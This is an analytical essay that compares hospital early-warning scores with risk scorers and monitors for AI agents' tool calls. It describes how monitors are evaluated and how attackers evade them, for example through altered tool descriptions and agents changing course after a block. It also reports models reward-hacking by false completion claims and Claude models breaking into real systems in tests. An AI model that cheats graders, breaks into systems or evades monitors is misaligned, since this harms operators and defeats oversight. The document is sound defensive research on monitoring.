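| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

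Published accounts disagree about where the points in the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) came from. Holland and Kellett (2023), in *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score*, describe NEWS as a slightly modified version of ViEWS, a score derived mathematically from 198,755 sets of vital signs. Candel, Nissen and colleagues (2023), in *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score*, write that clinicians allocated the points by consensus. The original report, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012), partly supports both accounts, because the committee started from ViEWS and made minor adjustments based on its members' clinical opinion. Data therefore shaped the points, but nobody set them in proportion to the logarithms of likelihood ratios.

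Committee members then tested NEWS against 33 other scores, and it came first. According to the Royal College of Physicians, the test used 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 admissions, the same totals that Holland and Kellett give for the derivation of ViEWS. NEWS was therefore probably tested on the data its points came from, which would inflate its result. Other hospitals have since reported good results, so its reputation doesn't depend on that test alone.

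The signs overlap because one illness changes several of them. The College notes that a patient's temperature seldom rises without a faster pulse or faster breathing. Someone with a temperature of 38.5 °C, a pulse of 115 and 22 breaths a minute gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points, enough for an urgent review, but may have a single ordinary infection. Holland and Kellett point out that such changes can be an appropriate response to illness. The College, however, argues that because the signs overlap, several disturbed signs are a more reliable warning than one. Both could be right, because, as with rules A and B, adding the points exaggerates the risk only if the signs are more strongly correlated among patients who stay well than among those who deteriorate.

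Scoring patients on oxygen causes a clearer problem. Some patients with chronic lung disease have a target saturation of 88–92%, so a reading of 90% while on oxygen is what their doctors want. Yet it scores 5 points, 3 for the saturation and 2 for the oxygen. The 2012 report predicted these alerts and accepted them because a clinician could review the patient and override the score. NEWS2 added a separate saturation scale for these patients on which 90% scores zero, so their total falls to 2. Holland and Kellett report that the revision made the score more complicated and less accurate overall, with no benefit for the patients it was meant to help.

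For most other patients, the oxygen points are a useful correction because oxygen treatment raises the saturation reading. A saturation of 96% is more worrying in someone who needs extra oxygen to reach it.

### The eCARTv5 validation

The largest comparison comes from Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. Their model uses *gradient-boosted trees*, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained it on 901,491 admissions and tested it on 1,769,461 past admissions at 21 other hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours, and it made a new prediction whenever staff recorded something new, about 75 times per admission.

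Their main measure is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Here, the AUC is the chance that a random observation from before a deterioration scores higher than a random one from a stable period, which is the same measure of ranking that Ustun and Rudin used. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last two columns of the table use each score's usual threshold for moderate risk.

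| Score | Type | AUC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Boosted trees | 0.834 | 51.8% | 9.0% |
| eCARTv2 | Logistic regression | 0.775 | 37.4% | 8.2% |
| NEWS | Points | 0.766 | 49.7% | 5.4% |
| Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) | Points | 0.704 | 38.9% | 5.7% |

eCARTv5 and NEWS detect about the same share of deteriorations at these thresholds, so their precision is comparable. A ward using eCARTv5 would get about 11 flags for each correct one, and a ward using NEWS would get 18 or 19. That is a large saving in staff time.

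This comparison is weaker evidence about trees versus points than it seems, because eCARTv5 has 97 inputs and NEWS has seven. The extra inputs include laboratory results, age and trends. Two of the most important are the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, whereas NEWS uses only the current readings. Churpek and colleagues suggest that eCARTv5 may have beaten eCARTv2 because of the trees, the trends or more recent training data, but their study can't separate the effects of the three.

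The older logistic model, eCARTv2, is a better guide to what fitted weights can add. In a later run on 205,946 new admissions, its AUC was 0.768, barely above the 0.767 for NEWS. Among patients with COVID-19, NEWS ranked risk better, with an AUC of 0.793 against 0.757. Churpek's group had built eCARTv2 in 2014, before the disease existed. NEWS is even older, but its points may have suited the new patients better because they weren't tuned to any particular hospital's past cases.

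NEWS also beat the logistic model in one of the three health systems in the later run (0.768 against 0.734). The published results for past admissions show a larger lead for NEWS, 0.808 against 0.754, but this is probably a misprint. In the same table, eCARTv2 beats eCARTv5 in another health system, although according to the text eCARTv5 was best at every hospital. Swapping eCARTv2's figures for those two systems would remove both anomalies.

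### Six scores at Yale

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. Two were commercial models that many hospitals use, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index. The researchers evaluated all the scores at the same moments in each patient's stay, then set thresholds to roughly match the detection rate of NEWS at 5 points.

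| Score | AUC | Detection rate | Precision | Flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 52.2% | 17.3% | 5.8 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51.5% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 50.1% | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 43.7% | 8.2% | 12.2 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 51.2% | 6.9% | 14.5 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 15.9 |

NEWS, a point score that a nurse can add up by hand, therefore beat two proprietary models. Its AUC is practically the same as the Rothman Index's, yet the Rothman Index raises about 40% more flags for each correct one. AUC covers every threshold, including many that no hospital would use, so two scores with similar AUCs can perform differently at the threshold a hospital does use.

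Counting patients instead of observations gives similar results for the leading scores. eCARTv5 flagged 73,761 admissions at some point and caught 13,989 deteriorations. NEWS flagged 115,301 and caught 14,055, only 66 more. The Rothman Index flagged fewer admissions per deterioration caught than NEWS (6.5 against 8.2), but it also caught a smaller share of deteriorations (71% against 84%). Raising the NEWS threshold to 7 points lowers its ratio to 4.6 and its detection to 67%, so comparing scores by this ratio can be very misleading when their detection rates differ.

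The timing of alarms also matters. At the high-risk thresholds, the median time from first alarm to deterioration was 11 hours for eCARTv5, 8 hours for NEWS, and one hour for Epic's index, which leaves little time to act.

These results call for some caution because Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and both Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from a patent on eCART. The two studies also share several authors and may share patients, because both used hospitals in Connecticut. These financial interests can't easily explain why NEWS beat the other two companies' models by so much, though eCART also benefits when rival models perform poorly.

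Edelson and colleagues mention two studies at other hospitals, however, in which Epic's index appeared to beat NEWS. One of them counted a call to the hospital's emergency team as a deterioration. If staff could see Epic's index when they decided whether to call, a high index could have prompted the very call it was supposed to predict.

### Better weights or more information?

Candel and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of better weights. They kept the ranges that NEWS uses for each vital sign and fitted new points with logistic regression on 95,553 Dutch emergency patients, but they also added age and sex. In a test on 14,809 Danish patients, the refitted version had an AUC of 0.87 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.82 for NEWS.

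Most of this gain seems to come from including the patient's age. Among Danish patients aged 66 to 80, the new score had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for NEWS. Among those over 80, the new score had 0.77 and NEWS had 0.78. The gain was sizeable only among patients under 66, from 0.82 to 0.86, and few of them died. Every version that Candel and colleagues fitted included age, so the study can't show the effect of new weights alone.

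In the new score, fever gets no points, perhaps because a fast pulse and fast breathing already provide most of the same evidence, or because patients who can mount a fever tend to survive. Slow breathing lost its points too. An 85-year-old gets 6 points for age alone, twice the maximum NEWS gives for any vital sign.

Adding information improves predictions even when a score's weights stay the same. *Predicting in-hospital mortality and unanticipated admissions to the intensive care unit* combined an unchanged NEWS with a score for blood tests, which raised the AUC from 0.877 to 0.901 in Portsmouth and from 0.898 to 0.916 in Oxford. Converting measurements to points also discards information. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* notes that NEWS2 has only two categories for oxygen treatment, so a patient on a little oxygen and one on a great deal both get 2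 points. eCARTv5 uses the actual oxygen percentage, which is one of its most important inputs.

Two recent British studies report much larger gains. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) used *average precision*, which averages precision over all levels of detection. NEWS scored 0.12 on emergency admissions in Salford, and a language model that read the triage nurse's notes scored 0.92. Boosted trees rose from 0.39 to 0.70 with more blood tests and measures of frailty, so extra information again made a big difference.

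However, the Salford models also received each patient's main diagnosis. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) excluded diagnoses because clinical coders usually assign the final ones after discharge. Watson and colleagues describe their data as admission data, but if coders filled in any of the diagnoses later, the models' inputs may have included information about the outcomes they were predicting.

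Joshi and colleagues' own model, which uses the NEWS2 total as one of its inputs, estimates how a patient's risk changes from hour to hour. Its red alert had a precision of 60%, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at 7 points or more. The researchers set the red threshold at 80 to maximize precision, although a threshold of 20 had performed about as well as NEWS2 at 7 in their validation data. They describe detection as comparable, but such a strict threshold would normally miss more patients, and it probably accounts for some of the gap in precision.

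The same team tried logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees before settling on this model. Even with about 2,000 deteriorations to learn from, all three did worse than NEWS2, whose points a committee adjusted by hand.

### Calibration and patients' outcomes

Converting a NEWS total into a probability of death can produce errors for whole groups of patients. Candel and colleagues found that probabilities based on NEWS were nearly right for the Danish patients as a whole, with a calibration intercept of 0.20 and a slope of 0.98. But the intercept was −1.05 for patients under 66 and 0.94 for those over 80, so the predicted odds of death were almost three times too high for the younger group and about two and a half times too low for the oldest. These errors nearly cancel in the overall figure. Including age moved the intercepts closer to zero, to −0.52 and −0.25 respectively.

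eCARTv5 also reaches staff as a score from 0 to 100. When it was 97 or more, only 14.2% of observations preceded a deterioration. The probabilities underneath were close to the observed rates at low scores and too low at high ones, with an intercept of 0.36 and a slope of 1.07 in the later run. If both numbers come from a single fit, a stated 10% meant about 12%, and a stated 25% meant about 31%.

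None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether patients did better. Edelson and colleagues cite two earlier programmes that were associated with fewer deaths among high-risk patients. One of them used a previous version of eCART. Churpek and colleagues caution that a more accurate score helps only if the deterioration was preventable and the score prompts staff to do something that saves lives.

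An effective score can look inaccurate. Holland and Kellett explain that when NEWS prompts a treatment that prevents a death, the alarm counts as false. They compare the score to a fire alarm, which people should judge by the fires it helps to put out. Agent monitors can mostly avoid this problem by labelling the action rather than its outcome, since an attempt to send out a password file is risky whether or not somebody blocks it.

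The opposite mistake is to define the outcome using the score being tested. In *Development and Validation of a NEWS2-Enhanced Multivariable Prediction Model for Clinical Deterioration*, Lo Conte, Fruscoloni and colleagues (2025) counted patients in Siena as high risk if their NEWS2 later reached 7, then used NEWS2 at admission to predict this. The model's validation AUC was 0.758 for that outcome and 0.716 for death. A team would make the same mistake if it labeled agent actions as risky because its old monitor had blocked them, and this would make the old monitor look very accurate.

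### A protocol for replacing a point score

The hospital studies usually change the weights, the method and the inputs together. A team that wants to replace an agent monitor's points can test four versions that change one thing at a time:

| Version | What it sees | How it scores | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | Rule hits | Existing points | |
| Relearned points | Rule hits | New points, still added up | Better weights |
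| Model on the same inputs | Rule hits | Boosted trees, for example | A different way of combining hits |
| Full model | Rule hits and new facts | The same kind of model | More information |

Hospital researchers most often leave out the version with relearned points. The web firewall tests included the first three versions, and relearning the points produced nearly all the improvement. If the same happens with an agent monitor, the team can update its table of points without changing the rest of the system.

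All four versions should score the same actions, using only what was known just before each action ran. The team should fit the new versions on earlier actions and test them on later ones, without splitting any session between the two sets. Reviewers who label the test actions shouldn't see any of the scores.

The team then sets each version's threshold so that all of them catch the same number of risky actions, and counts how many actions each one flags. The team doesn't need to know how many risky actions every version missed, because that number is the same for all of them. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on actions that at least one version flags, but they still need a random sample of the rest to estimate the detection rate and check calibration.

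Point totals are coarse, so it is often impossible to compare scores at exactly the same detection rate. At Yale, MEWS detected 43.7% where the other scores detected 50% to 52%, which makes its precision look better than it should. Flagging a random subset of the actions tied at the cutoff solves this. With this method, in the invented example with rules A, B and C, the plain sum needs about 250 flags to catch 14 of the 100 risky actions, and jointly fitted points need about 105.

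Calibration needs to be checked separately for each deployment and for each large group within it, such as coding agents and customer-service agents. An overall figure could hide errors that cancel out, as it did for young and old patients in Denmark. For a fair comparison, the current score's totals should be converted to probabilities using the same local data as its alternatives.

The next stage is a silent trial, in which the new version scores live actions but nobody sees the results. Churpek and colleagues ran a silent trial in hospitals, then recalculated the scores for 162,335 of the admissions from stored records. The AUC was 0.817 live and 0.825 from the records. The difference probably arose partly because staff had corrected or backdated some measurements. The live system had also produced 12% more scores. An agent team's recalculated scores could also differ from its live ones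 if, for example, its list of known hosts has been updated since the action ran.

Finally, the team can randomly assign live sessions to the old or the new version and compare how many risky actions go through and how much time reviewers spend. Hospitals rarely run this kind of trial. Holland and Kellett found only two randomised trials of emergency response teams, both flawed, and doubted that an ethics committee would approve a definitive one.

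### Where agents differ from patients

Risky agent actions may be much rarer than patient deteriorations, which followed about 1.1% of the observations at Yale. If only one action in 1,000 were risky, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one NEWS flag in 110 would be correct, compared with one eCARTv5 flag in 55. eCARTv5 would still halve the number of flags reviewed for each risky action found, but reviewers would probably ignore flags from either system.

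Vital signs also mean much the same thing everywhere. A pulse of 135 is alarming in both Denmark and Connecticut, which helps explain why one table of points works fairly well in so many hospitals. But whether reading a credentials file is suspicious depends on the agent's task. A good result at one company is therefore weaker evidence about other companies than a good result at one hospital is about other hospitals.

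The biggest difference from AI agents is that patients don't adapt to the score, so a hospital can replay old records to learn roughly what a new score would have caught. Agents and attackers change course after a block, as the rewritten firewall attacks showed, so replaying old logs can't show what an agent would have done after a block that never happened. A team should also test agents in a sandbox where they keep working after each block, and count the sessions in which a risky action eventually gets through.

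## Published risk scorers for agents' tool calls

At least five research systems from 2026 score an agent's actions before they run. Of these, only NEXUS produces a score that its developers tested as the probability that something is unsafe, and that test has problems. The others produce a ranking, a running total or a set of separate limits, even where their developers call them calibrated.

### How NEXUS decides

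Hossain and colleagues designed NEXUS to check an agent's whole plan of tool calls before any of them runs. Each call has labels for its type of tool, the permissions it needs, its cost, and whether it is irreversible or touches sensitive data.

Nine rules check the plan. They cover missing permissions, irreversible actions, sensitive data, network access, spending limits, suspicious patterns, insecure settings, wildcards that select many files at once, and privileged operations that follow from untrusted input. Each hit has a severity of low, medium, high or critical.

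An argument inspector then searches the details of each call for passwords, sensitive file paths, sensitive database fields and suspicious web addresses. Its findings count as violations, just like rule hits.

Separately, a logistic regression estimates the probability that the plan is unsafe, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. The regression doesn't see the rule hits. It uses nine features of the plan:

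- the total number of steps, and the numbers of file, database and network steps
- the number of different types of tool, and the total cost
- whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something

The policy goes down this list and uses the first row that applies:

| Violations found | Probability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more critical | Any | Block |
| One critical | 75% or more | Block |
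| One critical | Below 75% | Ask the user |
| At least one high | Any | Ask the user |
| At least one medium | Any | Send back for revision |
| None of these | 70% or more | Ask the user |
| None of these | Below 70% | Allow |

NEXUS counts critical violations and otherwise goes by the most severe violation, so six medium violations lead to a revision, just as one does. Palo Alto Networks adds up points instead, so six medium risks would make an agent Critical.

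### What the tests found

The main test used 128 synthetic plans, 103 of them unsafe. A plan counts as flagged here if it got any response other than "allow".

| Version | Unsafe plans flagged | Safe plans flagged | Correct choice among the four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 97 of 103 | 1 of 25 | 36.7% |
| Rules and argument inspector | 97 of 103 | 1 of 25 | 36.7% |
| Probability only | 39 of 103 | 0 of 25 | 19.5% |
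| All of NEXUS | 97 of 103 | 1 of 25 | 64.1% |

The probability improved NEXUS's choice of response but not its detection of unsafe plans. The whole improvement came from 35 plans with exactly one critical violation. Under the rules alone, these plans were referred to the user, whereas NEXUS correctly blocked all of them. A much simpler policy that blocks on any critical violation would also have got these 35 right. Hossain and colleagues don't report a comparison with that policy, so the test can't show that the probability was needed.

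NEXUS still chose the wrong response for 46 plans. Seven were the missed and wrongly flagged plans in the table, and the other 39 were unsafe plans that it did flag. According to the paper's appendix, NEXUS correctly handled every plan that called for a question or a revision, so the 39 must be plans it should have blocked. Leaving such plans to a user is risky if users approve nearly everything.

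The results were weaker on plans that didn't come from the same templates. On 564 records from R-Judge, a public benchmark of agent runs, NEXUS caught seven more unsafe runs than the rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Hossain and colleagues also wrote 200 plans that deliberately avoid the rules' vocabulary. NEXUS flagged 142 of the 165 unsafe plans, but also 16 of the 35 safe ones. It never recommended a revision, although 40 plans needed one. GPT-4o chose the right response for 55.5% of these plans, compared with a reported 43.5% for NEXUS. However, GPT-4o took over a second per plan, while NEXUS took a fifth of a millisecond.

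### Figures that don't fit together

Hossain and colleagues report 428 synthetic plans in total, but they list 300 for training, 63 for choosing thresholds and 128 for testing, which add up to 491. The training and test plans alone add up to 428, so the 63 plans probably come from one of those sets. If they come from the test set, the thresholds were chosen on plans that were later used for testing.

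They also give two accounts of how they chose the thresholds. In one, thresholds of 30% and 10% did better on the 63 plans, but the defaults of 75% and 70% did slightly better on the test set. In the other, they chose 75% and 70% using the 63 plans. The test accuracies they quote for the two settings, 66.7% and 65.1%, are impossible with 128 plans but match 42 and 41 correct out of 63. Any advantage from this is probably small, because accuracy was at least 59.4% at every setting they list, still far above the 36.7% for rules alone.

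The calibration results have a more serious problem. On the 128 test plans, NEXUS had an expected calibration error of 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points, and a Brier score of 0.041. But the probability alone, with a threshold of 70%, missed 64 unsafe plans. Each of these plans had a stated probability below 70%, so each has a squared error of at least 0.3², or 0.09. Even if every other plan had no error at all, the Brier score would be at least:

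64 × 0.09 / 128 = 0.045

The two results therefore can't describe the same model on the same plans.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability from this benchmark would need correcting before use, because 80% of its plans are unsafe. A plan given a 75% probability of being unsafe is slightly less likely to be unsafe than the benchmark's average plan. If one live plan in 1,000 were unsafe, the corrected probability for that plan would be about 0.07%, but NEXUS would still treat the original 75% as a reason to block.

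The evidence for the argument inspector is also contradictory. Hossain and colleagues credit it with a large gain on plans that access sensitive data, where their figures imply that the rules alone missed 16 of 19 plans. Yet the rules alone missed only six unsafe plans in the whole test.

### Can one file count as two violations?

Reading a sensitive file could trigger both the rule for sensitive data and the argument inspector's check for sensitive paths. NEXUS puts both findings in one list and doesn't remove duplicates. If both are critical, a single read reaches the threshold of two critical findings, and NEXUS blocks the plan without using the probability.

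Whether the inspector can turn one critical violation into two depends on the rules' severities, which the paper gives only for the last three rules. The test results suggest that this rarely mattered. If it had happened often, adding the inspector to the rules would have changed some questions into blocks. The share of correct responses stayed at 36.7%, so either no questions became blocks or the gains and losses cancelled out. A team copying the design could avoid the problem by counting at most one critical violation per file.

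When a plan has one critical violation, the policy uses the probability as a second check before blocking it, but this check may partly duplicate the rules. The probability depends partly on whether a step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something, and the rules test for some of the same things. A deletion might therefore cause the critical violation and also raise the probability that leads to the block.

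### STARS: a weighted blend that ranks

STARS scores each call separately, using a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues start with a fixed score for each skill, based on its permissions, description and origin. For example, permission to run code has a weight of 1.00, compared with 0.65 for reading files and 0.24 for sending email.

A second score, computed for each call, depends on the intent of the user's request, how sensitive the details are, how trustworthy earlier tool results were, what has happened so far, and whether untrusted content is flowing into a risky action such as an outgoing message. STARS rescales both scores to a common range and combines them, by default weighting the fixed score 55% and the call-specific score 45%.

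The hardest test used 450 calls with a type of attack absent from the training data. In this attack, a tool returns text containing hidden instructions. The table shows each method's average precision and the share of its 45 top-ranked calls that were high-risk.

| Calls ranked by | Average precision | High-risk share of the top 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.364 | 36% |
| Fixed score for the skill | 0.339 | 8% |
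| Score for the particular call | 0.405 | 53% |
| Blend | 0.439 | 56% |

The fixed score did worse than random order, perhaps because hidden instructions often misuse ordinary tools. Scoring the particular call worked much better. The blend was only slightly better in practice than the call-specific score, putting 25 high-risk calls in the top 45 instead of 24. On familiar attacks, the corresponding numbers were 9 and 8, and random order would have found 7 or 8.

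STARS is a weighted point total that has been tested as a ranking. Zhang and colleagues call the blend calibrated, but they mean that they rescaled the scores and tuned the weights. They set the target for each call to 0 if the right decision was to allow it, 0.5 if it was to escalate and 1 if it was to block, then adjusted these values with a formula based on features such as the type of attack. A score of 0.5 therefore means roughly "escalate", not that half of such calls are harmful, so it can't be checked as a probability.

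Their results also show that ranking quality alone does not determine how many malicious calls a scorer catches or how many benign calls it blocks. They compared two settings with the same reported ranking quality but different thresholds. On the new type of attack, one setting caught 34 of 216 malicious calls and blocked none of the 234 benign ones, while the other caught 112 malicious calls and blocked 79 benign ones.

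### Signals from inside the model

A team that runs its own model can also monitor the model's internal activations. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested this in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, using a text game in which an agent does household tasks. They added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished, and trained several versions of the Qwen model on different mixtures of honest and cheating examples.

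Before each action, they measured how closely the model's activations resembled those of a cheating model, and how uncertain the model was about its next word. They also recorded the context, including the step number and the previous action. A logistic regression used these signals to predict whether the next action would be bad. These are the average precisions for two definitions of "bad":

| Inputs | Any undesirable action (53% of steps) | Explicit cheating (2.5% of steps) |
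|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.53 | 0.025 |
| Activations | 0.549 | 0.134 |
| Activations, uncertainty and context | 0.693 | 0.137 |

Context and uncertainty helped a lot in detecting undesirable actions in general, many of which were invalid or unhelpful moves. For explicit cheating, which is closer to a risky action, activations alone worked nearly as well as the full set of inputs. A reviewer who checked the fifth of steps scored riskiest would find 68% of the cheating using activations alone and 60% using all the inputs.

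A high activation score also didn't mean that cheating was likely. The version trained only on cheating examples had an average score of 0.97 and cheated on about 1% of steps, while a version trained on an even mixture averaged 0.89 and cheated on about 22%. The paper gives rates twice as high, apparently because it counts each act of cheating under two labels. The mixed-data version accounted for about three quarters of all the cheating, so the regression may have succeeded partly by distinguishing between versions.

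The output has the form of a probability, and Wilhelm and Kao call their approach context-calibrated, but they tested only how well it ranks steps and didn't report a calibration error. The large difference between the two versions suggests that one conversion from score to probability wouldn't work for both.

### A cost budget for the whole run

Small risks can add up to a serious one over a long run, so *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a budget of 20 cost units. Before each step, the system generates 200 possible results of the action, estimates the cost of each, and averages roughly the worst 5%. This is meant to catch rare but very harmful results that an ordinary average would hide. If the figure exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and the agent tries another. After about three failed attempts, the run ends with a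 safe reply.

The cost of an action comes partly from a formula with hand-set numbers:

cost = level × operation × outside target × personal data + penalty for the tool's name

The level is 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, from low to critical. The operation factor is 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for anything irreversible. An outside target multiplies the cost by 1.8. The examples below leave out any increase for personal data:

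| Action | Level | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Low | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Write a file | Medium | 2 × 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Message a colleague with a tool named "send_message" | High | 6 × 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Email a colleague with a tool named "send_email" | Critical | 12 × 1.8 | 21.6 |
| Message an outside address with "send_message" | Critical | 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 | 38.9 |

The formula counts some facts twice. "Send" and "email" are both on its list of dangerous words, and two such words make a tool critical, so "send_email" scores twice as high as "send_message" and exceeds the whole budget. An outside address raises the level from high to critical and also multiplies the score by 1.8, so the same message scores 3.6 times as high. Harmless steps also add up, and eight ordinary file writes score 20.8 in total. Sematext had the same problem with long sessions.

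A language model also rates each action, and the system combines its rating with the formula in a way the paper doesn't specify. The final costs are probably often lower, because agents with this protection still completed most of their usual tasks. With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 3.9%, and the task completion rate rose from 57% to 63%.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. The language model's instructions include an optional field for the attacker's goal, which a real monitor wouldn't know. If this field was filled in during the tests, the system had an unfair advantage. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 37%, but this is the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete. By the same measure, an agent with no protection has a false-positive rate of 43%, even though none of its actions are flagged.

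The output is a point total that mixes likelihood with severity. Pan and colleagues tested it by counting successful attacks and completed tasks. They didn't test whether a score of 10 corresponds to any particular risk.

### Separate limits instead of a total

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) also tracks what an agent does over a whole run, but it doesn't add different kinds of risk together. In one example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

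Before a task starts, a language model turns the user's request into limits, such as one permitted email recipient or a maximum total payment. It also identifies the type of task and looks up the set of tools such tasks normally use. During the run, ordinary software blocks any call that breaks these limits or uses a tool outside that set.

RATION also keeps running counts of tool calls, of calls that change something or contact a third party, and of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. The limit for each count is its 95th percentile across past harmless runs of the same type. When a count passes its limit, the software prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that limit by half.

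These limits can be set from a history of normal runs, without labelled attacks. About 5% of harmless tasks should exceed each limit. With three limits, between 5% and 15% of harmless tasks would be interrupted at least once, probably nearer 5%, because long runs tend to be high on all three counts.

The researchers switched on one kind of control at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks:

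| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single calls, from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also the three running counts | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits taken from the user's request accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. The running counts stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. In a second test, on telecom tasks, 6.4% of attacks succeeded with or without the counts. A count can't catch an attack that needs only one or two calls.

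The results also got worse when attackers adapted to the system. On the telecom tasks, an automated search for better attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time. Most of the successful attacks relied on altered tool descriptions, which the system treats as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the success rate to 1.2%.

RATION doesn't produce a point total or a probability. It also doesn't rank actions, so it wouldn't help a reviewer with time for 50 cases choose which ones to review. But it never adds the counts together, so overlap between them can't inflate a total.

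NEXUS can track a session in a similar way, by recording which sensitive data the agent has seen, which permissions it has used, how many unsafe attempts it has made and how much it has spent. On 120 sessions that Hossain and colleagues invented, this raised the number of dangerous turns caught from 0 to all 95, with no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. They note that nobody has tested the method on records of real agents.

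### When harmful and harmless actions look the same

An agent that looks up someone's address and then writes a message may be arranging a delivery or sending a threat. A monitor given only the sequence of tools can't distinguish the two.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, includes many pairs of this kind. Hossain and colleagues gave NEXUS the list of tools for 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, without the users' requests. Their reported precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and 120 of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so a flag was almost no evidence that a task was harmful. The rules alone did equally badly.

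Neither different weights nor calibration can fix this. When the hits are equally common in harmful and harmless tasks, even a perfectly calibrated monitor can only assign every task the base rate of harm.

The information a monitor needs depends on where the harm comes from. If an attacker has planted instructions in a document, the user's request shows what the agent should be doing, so RATION can allow an email to the recipient the user named and block the same email to anyone else. Checking actions against the user's request doesn't help with AgentHarm, where the request itself is harmful. There, the monitor has to judge the request or read the content of the message.

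### The comparison that is still missing

None of these five papers compares a sum of points with a calibrated combination of the same hits on the same agent logs. The closest evidence comes from NEXUS, for which Hossain and colleagues also trained several models on the synthetic plans. A logistic regression on the nine plan features, without the rules, detected 94.2% of unsafe plans, the same share as the rules. Earlier, the probability alone had detected only 38%, presumably because it used a higher threshold.

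With the argument inspector's findings added as inputs, logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees all detected 94.2% of unsafe plans with no false alarms. As with the web firewall, the more complex models did no better than a weighted sum, here logistic regression. But the plans came from a small set of templates, so the test plans probably resembled the training plans closely. The experiment also didn't include an additive point score for the rule hits.

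Researchers could test this directly using the same protocol as a team replacing its point score. They would score the same logged actions with hand-set points, with points based on each rule's own likelihood ratio, and with jointly fitted weights, then calibrate all three on the same data. The log should come from a period when the monitor recorded hits without blocking anything, so that its decisions didn't change what the agents did next.

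The main difficulty is finding enough risky actions. Suppose that, with the same number of flags, 15% of all risky actions are caught only by the fitted weights and 5% only by the hand-set points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the test set would need about 155 risky actions. If one action in 1,000 is risky, that requires a log of about 155,000 actions, plus more for fitting and calibration. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls shows that a large company has logs of this size, but a model rated those calls, and people would have to label at least the likely risky ones.

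A smaller version would take little work because the code and data for NEXUS are public. Anyone could assign points to its severity levels, add them up and compare the totals with fitted weights. R-Judge would be a better test than the synthetic plans, because the people who wrote the rules didn't write its records. Unsafe runs are far more common in R-Judge than in live traffic, so it could show which method ranks actions better, but the probabilities would still need testing on real logs.

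## Keeping the score accurate after deployment

Once a monitor is running, it affects which outcomes its team sees. If it blocks an upload, nobody finds out whether the upload would have done harm, and if it lets one through without a flag, usually nobody reviews it. The new labels therefore come mostly from flagged actions, and a score refitted on them can drift without anyone noticing.

### Outcomes nobody sees

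For agents, the gap left by blocked actions is the smaller one, because a reviewer can still read the blocked call and judge whether it deserved stopping. The unflagged actions are harder. In the example with rules A, B and C, a team that reviews every action that triggers a rule reads 5,968 actions and finds 64 risky ones. Those reviews fit very different monitors equally well:

| Risky actions among the 94,032 that trigger no rule | Detection rate |
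|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 36 (the true number) | 64% |
| 360 | 15% |

Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while collecting files for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude did not review the other 98% of the transcripts, so the result depends on the scan having looked for the right signs.

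### How lenders guess at refused applicants

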